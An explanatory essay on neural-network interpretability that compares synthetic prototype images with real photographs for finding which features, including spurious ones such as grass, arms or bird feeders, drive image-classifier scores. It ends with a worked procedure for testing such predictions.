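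Even when the function is simple, a prototype can show that two features raise the score without showing which matters more. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of yellowness and dimples, each between 0 and 1. Whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, the prototype is a fruit with the most of both, which scores 1. But a smooth, fully yellow fruit scores 0.9 with the first weights and 0.1 with the second.

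### What does the theorem leave standing?

The theorem concerns the true maximum, but most researchers add a regulariser, which sometimes helps. If we subtract the squared norm from the two weighted sums, the prototypes become (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45). A reader can now work out the weights from them, as with the "dog" prototype of the four-pixel classifier, but only if the reader already knows that the score is a weighted sum. In an unknown network, the score could be lower almost anywhere away from the prototype without changing which image the search returns.

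If a class score runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images, every image closer than $0.5/L$ to a prototype that scores 1 must score above 0.5. This region is probably tiny for real classifiers. If a change of length 3, the limit that Santurkar and colleagues used in robust training, can move the score by 0.5, then $L$ is at least 1/6 and the region's radius is at most 3. By comparison, a 224 by 224 pixel image whose values each differ from the prototype's by 0.3 is about 116 away.

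The theorem also doesn't establish how often predictions fail. It shows that a misleading network exists for every method of guessing, but ordinary training may rarely produce one. It is therefore consistent with the theorem that people who were right in 82% of trials with synthetic images had learned something real about Inception-V1. But the theorem does mean that their success had to be measured, and that the result applies to that network and those test images.

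Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to predict. For units of Inception-V1, they measured the angle at which the search changed direction as it turned a photograph into a feature visualisation. Units whose search began in a straighter line scored higher in human experiments, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and not significant. They call the evidence very preliminary, which is fair because the result depends on looking only at the start of the path.

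### Do real examples escape the objection?

Nine photographs with known scores don't logically determine the network's function, because they fix it at only nine points and a sufficiently flexible network can do anything elsewhere. Top-scoring photographs are even less help in telling A from B, because both networks give high scores to nearly pure yellow fruit. Adding a half-yellow fruit and its score would distinguish A from B, but other networks would match A at all ten points and differ from it elsewhere. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to prototypes.

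One advantage of real images is that researchers can draw them at random from the kind of image they care about. Suppose someone looks at a prototype and decides that yellower fruit scores higher. They test this rule on 100 random pairs of photographs, and it picks the higher-scoring one in 90 of them. With 95% confidence, the rule is right for between about 82% and 95% of all such pairs. This method works for any network, whether the rule came from a prototype, a set of photographs or a hunch. The nine highest-scoring photographs can't provide such an estimate because they aren't a random sample.

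## What does each kind of image reveal that the other hides?

Researchers can use random photographs to test a rule about what a classifier responds to, but they must first come up with the rule. Prototypes and real photographs tend to suggest different rules. The usual argument for prototypes, made in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, is that a high "lawn mower" score for a photograph of a lawn mower on grass doesn't tell us whether the grass contributed. If a synthetic image made to raise the score contains grass, we can be more confident that the classifier uses it. Real images are also limited because a researcher may not know which data the network was trained on, and even a huge collection lacks many of the images that would activate a unit.

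The best-known example comes from *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka. Their synthetic images for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arms stand out in these images because a picture of a dumbbell doesn't need them, whereas a viewer has no reason to find them odd in photographs of weightlifters. They are a good reason to suspect that the classifier uses arms to recognise dumbbells, but confirming this would require testing it on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

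### Does optimisation separate causes from correlates?

*Feature Visualization* makes the general claim that optimisation separates what causes a network's behaviour from what merely accompanies the causes. The reasoning is sound for a search with no model of real images, because if grass has no effect on the score, nothing in the gradient would add grass to the image.

A small example shows when the claim holds. Suppose each photograph has two features, the amount of mower and the amount of grass. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Network A's "lawn mower" score is the amount of mower, and network B's is the amount of grass. The table gives the two amounts, mower first.

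| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average photograph with a score of 3 | (3, 2.4) | (2.4, 3) |
| Prototype, squared-norm penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Prototype, exact model of $p(x)$ | (1, 0.8) | (0.8, 1) |

High-scoring photographs show a mower on grass for both networks. The penalised prototypes fully distinguish the two networks, since A's has no grass and B's has no mower. When the prior is an exact model of real images, A's prototype contains grass again, in the same proportion to the mower as in the photographs. The more faithfully a prior reproduces the correlations in photographs, the harder it is to tell from a prototype which of the correlated features the network responds to.

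The lawn mower prototype in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* came from a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, so its grass is weaker evidence than the original argument needs.

Grass causes network B's lawn mower score to rise, even though it doesn't determine whether an object is a lawn mower. A prototype can expose a spurious feature like this, but only a person who knows what lawn mowers are can recognise it as spurious. The search also shows only that grass raises the score of an already extreme image, so the effect on an ordinary photograph could be much smaller.

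Real photographs can also separate the two networks if we don't choose only the top-scoring ones. A photograph of an empty lawn, with features (0, 2), scores 0 on network A and 2 on network B. Top-scoring photographs rarely include such cases.

### Gowns and mortarboards

Tagade and Rumbelow used prototypes from ResNet-18 to make two predictions, then tested them on real photographs. The "academic gown" prototype prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more accurately on lighter-skinned than on darker-skinned people. Because the prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had a much weaker face, they also predicted that the network would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown when a face was visible.

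| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | – |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | – |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

All the differences go in the predicted direction, but the gown result is weak. Tagade and Rumbelow say they collected 50 images for each group, but accuracy on 50 images has to be a multiple of 2%, so 72.5% is impossible. Groups of 40 would fit both reported figures, with 29 correct answers (72.5%) and 24 (60%). With either group size, a gap at least this large would appear about a fifth to a quarter of the time if skin tone made no difference. They would have needed about 220 images per group to detect a true gap of 12.5 points four times out of five.

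The mortarboard result is more convincing. Tagade and Rumbelow made sure that the pictures with faces contained no gowns, and the average probability of "academic gown" still rose from 0.05 to 0.25. They had predicted this specific error, not just a general fall in accuracy. They don't report how many photographs they used. The smallest sets that fit the percentages are 13 without a face and 44 with one, and with so few the gap in accuracy could be chance. With 39 and 44, it would be fairly strong evidence (p of about 0.01). Part of the gap could also arise because a cap on someone's head may fill less of the picture than a cap photographed alone.

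Tagade and Rumbelow then looked at the ImageNet training photographs and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented. They give no count, but it would be easy to get one from a random sample of gown photographs. A single prototype can't provide a count, because a light-skinned face could appear in it whether 60% or 99% of the people in the class have light skin. But counting the photographs wouldn't show whether the imbalance affects the classifier.

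The paper describes its approach as independent of data because the prototypes suggested the predictions without a test set, but confirming those predictions still required real photographs. The study also had no comparison group that looked only at photographs of gowns and mortarboards. Such a group might well have guessed that faces matter, since someone is wearing the gown in nearly every photograph.

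### Range and graded responses

*Feature Visualization* points out that a search usually gives one extremely positive example, and perhaps a very negative one, whereas a dataset of real images also shows what activates a unit to every degree in between. Seeing that range would separate the two yellowness networks that had the same prototype.

One hidden unit of GoogLeNet shows how viewers can use each kind of image to correct what they infer from the other. An ordinary synthetic image for this unit contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Deliberately varied synthetic images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that it responds to fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this. They also included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog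 fur to activate the unit.

The spoon would be hard to guess from any of the synthetic images. A photograph that combines a texture with an unexpected object can show that the unit can activate without a dog, but only if the collection contains such a photograph. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015) raises this concern about using retrieved photographs to study variation within a class, because they reflect the biases of the database.

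### Searching ImageNet for spurious features

In the most extensive search for spurious features discussed here, *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used both kinds of image for different purposes. They looked for features they call harmful, which are enough to trigger a class label when the object is absent. A bird feeder next to a hummingbird might raise the "hummingbird" score without doing much damage, but the feeder is harmful if the classifier labels it "hummingbird" when no bird is there.

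They started with the last hidden layer of a robust ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units. For one class, they multiplied each activation by its weight for that class to get a list of contributions $\psi(x)$. The logit is the sum of this list plus a constant. They then applied principal component analysis to the class's training photographs. This finds directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the contributions vary most from one photograph to another. The part of the logit that belongs to direction $l$ is

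$$\alpha_l(x)=\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\langle\psi(x)-\bar\psi,\,v_l\rangle$$

where $\bar\psi$ is the class average. The second factor measures how far photograph $x$ lies along the direction, and the first converts that into logit points. Adding up $\alpha_l$ over all directions, plus a constant, gives the logit exactly. For "hummingbird", one direction corresponded to bird feeders. A feeder was visible in 15% of the training photographs, and part of one in another 15%.

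The search for each class then went as follows.

1. Take the 128 directions with the most variation. For each one, start from a plain grey image and change it over 200 steps to maximise $\alpha_l$, staying within a distance of 30 from the start.
2. Keep the ten directions whose synthetic images get the highest probability for the class.
3. Show a person each synthetic image, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$, and maps of the areas that contribute to it.
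4. Mark the direction as spurious if the synthetic image mainly shows something other than the class object, all five photographs contain that thing, and the maps highlight it rather than the object.

Each of these images maximises a single part of the logit, so they are not class prototypes. But the search never raises the class probability directly, so a high probability for an image of a feeder without a bird is informative. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the photographs and directions would in principle be enough to find spurious features, while the synthetic images are very useful for judging how harmful those features are.

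Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. One researcher marked 337 directions, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them. An earlier search, which relied mainly on maps over real photographs, listed 630 spurious features in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder. That search used looser criteria and a different network, so the totals aren't comparable.

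To confirm that the features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs without the class object. They ranked the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a separate collection, by $\alpha_l$. The highest-ranked included pictures of graffiti that four classifiers labelled "freight car" and pictures of plants that the same four labelled "koala". Three of the four were trained in the ordinary way, so the problem wasn't peculiar to the robust network. Some pictures of bees on a feeder were labelled "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

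The Spurious ImageNet test set contains 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, and each photograph shows the feature without the class object. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives a higher class probability to a random test photograph of the class than to a random picture showing only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignores the feature should score close to 1.

| Classifier | Training data | Average score |
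|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | about 21,000 classes, then the usual 1,000 | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | about 21,000 classes only | 0.931 |

The figure of 0.630 exaggerates the difference between the first network and the others, because Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the pictures by that network's activations. They also kept only pictures that at least two of four classifiers, including that network, had labelled with the class. The other rows give a fairer comparison, and they show that networks of different designs can share a spurious feature. Training on more classes reduces the problem, perhaps because some of these features, such as bird feeders and flags, then have their own classes.

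Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the logits. For the robust network, the average score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. This is direct evidence that those directions contributed to the errors, although choosing pictures for high values of $\alpha_l$ made a large effect likely. A version of the correction had smaller effects on other networks, for example raising the score of ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.819.

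### Separate prototypes for separate facets

A single prototype can also hide facets, or blend them into one image. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* was an early attempt to show the "styles" that a network recognises within a class such as "orange" or "pool table". Later descriptions of its method disagree. According to *Feature Visualization*, the method grouped the activations of training photographs and optimised an image for the centre of each group. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes it as blocking some of the network's pathways during backpropagation and showing only two facets per class.

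Their own method uses real photographs to decide where the search begins:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers, then to a point on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar photographs together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
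5. Use each blurry average as the starting image for activation maximisation.

For "bell pepper", clustering gave separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers and green ones on the plant. The images for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier and the front of a shop seen from a car park. For "bow tie", one image showed a tie on a white background and another showed cats wearing bow ties. Clustering can pick up facets that tend to be missing from top-scoring photographs, such as sliced bananas.

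Unexpectedly, CaffeNet's most confident labels for two of the "grocery store" images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Many training photographs labelled "grocery store" show rows of fruit, so the images reflect the class as ImageNet defines it. They also show how much the starting image and the regulariser can limit the search, since an unconstrained search could easily have made "grocery store" the top label.

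The starting images make it harder to tell what the network contributed. An average of 15 photographs of green peppers is already green, and the search may leave it that way. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so the method returns ten images even for a class with two real facets. One check would be to start the "bell pepper" search from the ten averages of another class. Any facets that still appeared would have to come from the network or the regulariser.

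Other methods produce variety without using photographs at all. *Feature Visualization* makes several images together and rewards them for being different. For each image, it records how strongly the channels of a layer respond at every position and computes

$$G_{ij}=\sum_{\text{positions}}a_i\,a_j$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of channels $i$ and $j$. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the images' lists of $G_{ij}$, and the search maximises it along with the activation. Suppose a layer has one channel for red peel and one for green. Two images with the same red pepper in different places have a similarity of 1, because adding over positions discards location. An image with only red peel and one with only green have a similarity of 0. The term therefore rewards a change of colour or texture but not a change of place.

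With this term, the images for one hidden unit showed several kinds of ball, and those for another showed cats, foxes and car bodies. But the term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, and divide a concept in unnatural ways. *Feature Visualization* notes that footballs would ideally appear in one image and tennis balls in another, and that methods based on real data may separate them more naturally.

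In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues list further ways to produce varied images, such as adding noise at every step or activating two units at once. For example, maximising a bird unit together with "apron" gives a different bird from maximising it together with "candles". They consider the success of these methods limited so far. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how different two images of the same class should be, or which measure of difference to use. Photographs provide at least a rough answer, because we can directly measure how much the network's activations vary across photographs of a class.

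### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, combined the two kinds of image on a much larger scale. They ran a million ImageNet training photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded the list of activations at one random position in each. They arranged the lists on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and made a synthetic image for each average. The photographs thus determine which combinations of activations appear in the atlas, and the synthetic images make them visible.

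Each cell also has an estimated effect on every class, again calculated by multiplying activations by the gradient of the class logit. These estimates make it possible to compare two similar classes by plotting which cells support one more than the other.

The comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver" showed something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba side. The same activations strongly supported "steam locomotive", so Carter and colleagues concluded that the network uses its locomotive features to recognise air tanks. On the "great white shark" side of a comparison with "grey whale", they found a feature that responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink inner mouth. They predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would change the network's label to "great white shark", and it did. A larger baseball changed the label to "baseball".

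This is perhaps the section's best argument for synthetic images, because typical photographs of sharks contain no baseballs. A person using real photographs would have to look outside the class and know what to look for. The atlas still needed real images, since it shows only combinations that occur in the sample.

Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs from the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two out of five photographs. Choosing the best corner and the most effective size for each photograph raised this to about one in two. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the label didn't change just because the patch covered the original object.

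The researchers had picked comparisons that looked promising, and they warn that many others reveal no such patch. They also tested only one network. Adversarial patches, which an algorithm optimises directly, work much more reliably, but making them doesn't require understanding the network first. The baseball's success is more interesting because people predicted it from the atlas.

### A comparison on concept directions

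Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, compared real and synthetic images as ways of finding spurious features. They studied concept directions in a late hidden layer of ResNet-50, not class outputs. A concept direction is a list of weights that a linear classifier learns to separate the activations of images with a concept, such as "car", from those of images without it.

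Such a direction can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Researchers trained a linear classifier for each of 148 concepts, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. On new images, the classifiers were right 81% of the time on average. The researchers then trained other classifiers using only images that lacked the concept but that the first classifier had misclassified as containing it. These were still right 74% of the time. In a related experiment, replacing the backgrounds of test photographs reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

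Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied what the directions represented using the photographs whose activations lay closest to each direction, synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and maps of the areas that contributed. The synthetic images for "car" contained roads and vegetation. The researchers report that the synthetic images and the maps consistently revealed spurious features, while the photographs gave an overview but were less effective.

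The comparison put real photographs at a disadvantage. For each concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ranked only the 100 test images that contained it. Every photograph ranked for "car" showed a car, so none could show that a road alone was enough. Ranking images without cars would have been closer to what Neuhaus and colleagues did. The researchers also based their verdict on their own reading of the images and did not count the spurious features each method found.

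However, for several concepts, including "building", the maps highlighted an upper corner of the photograph, possibly as a sign of sky. The researchers say that other visualisation methods don't easily detect this. A map over a real photograph can show that only the corner matters, which a synthetic image can't easily do, even if it includes a patch of sky.

### A procedure for one class

A researcher studying a class such as "dumbbell" can use each kind of image to look for what the other misses.

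1. Gather the photographs. Draw 100 at random from the class and order them by logit. Add the nine highest scorers, and cluster the whole class to find its less common facets.
2. Find high-scoring photographs from outside the class, as Neuhaus and colleagues did. These may show a spurious feature on its own.
3. Make the prototypes. Use several starting points and at least two strengths of regulariser, and start some searches from the average of each cluster.
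4. List every feature that appears much more often in one kind of image than in the other. Include features that appear in both but look suspicious, such as arms.
5. Turn each entry into a prediction that could fail, and write it down before testing.
6. Test the predictions on new or edited photographs, not on those that suggested them.

The list for "dumbbell" might look like this.

| Observation | Possible explanation | Prediction |
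|---|---|---|
| Arms appear in every prototype and in 70% of photographs | The score depends on arms | Removing the arm lowers the score |
| Racks of dumbbells appear only in photographs | The search missed a facet | Racks score about as high as single dumbbells |
| Prototypes repeat the texture of the grip | The texture is enough by itself | Close-ups of similar metal score high |
| Gym floors appear only in photographs | The classifier ignores the floor | Changing the floor makes little difference |

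Editing photographs is often more efficient than comparing two groups of them, because only the edited feature changes. The gown test compared different people in different pictures, which added a lot of variation. Removing part of a picture can itself change the network's score, so the test needs a control. For each of 100 new photographs, the researcher could make one copy without the arm and another without an equally large piece of background. If the copy without the arm scores lower in 65 of the 100 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation (p of about 0.004).

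It helps to choose the significance threshold in advance. With ten independent predictions and the usual 0.05, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass even if all are wrong. Dividing the threshold by ten gives 0.005, which the result for arms still passes.

The researcher should also test the suspicious feature without the object. Suppose the average logits for four sets of photographs are as follows.

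| | Without an arm | With an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Without a dumbbell | 2 | 5 |
| With a dumbbell | 9 | 12 |

An arm adds 3 points to the dumbbell score whether or not there is a dumbbell, so the classifier uses arms. If some other class usually scores about 7, an arm alone won't produce the label "dumbbell", and the feature isn't harmful in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense. An arm could still decide a close case, such as a dumbbell half hidden under a bench.

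If removing the arm from a real image has no more effect than removing background, the arms in the prototypes may have come from the prior. The researcher can check this by repeating the search with a weaker prior. If the arms still appear, the classifier may respond to them only in combination with something else in the prototype, and the researcher can edit the prototype to find out what.
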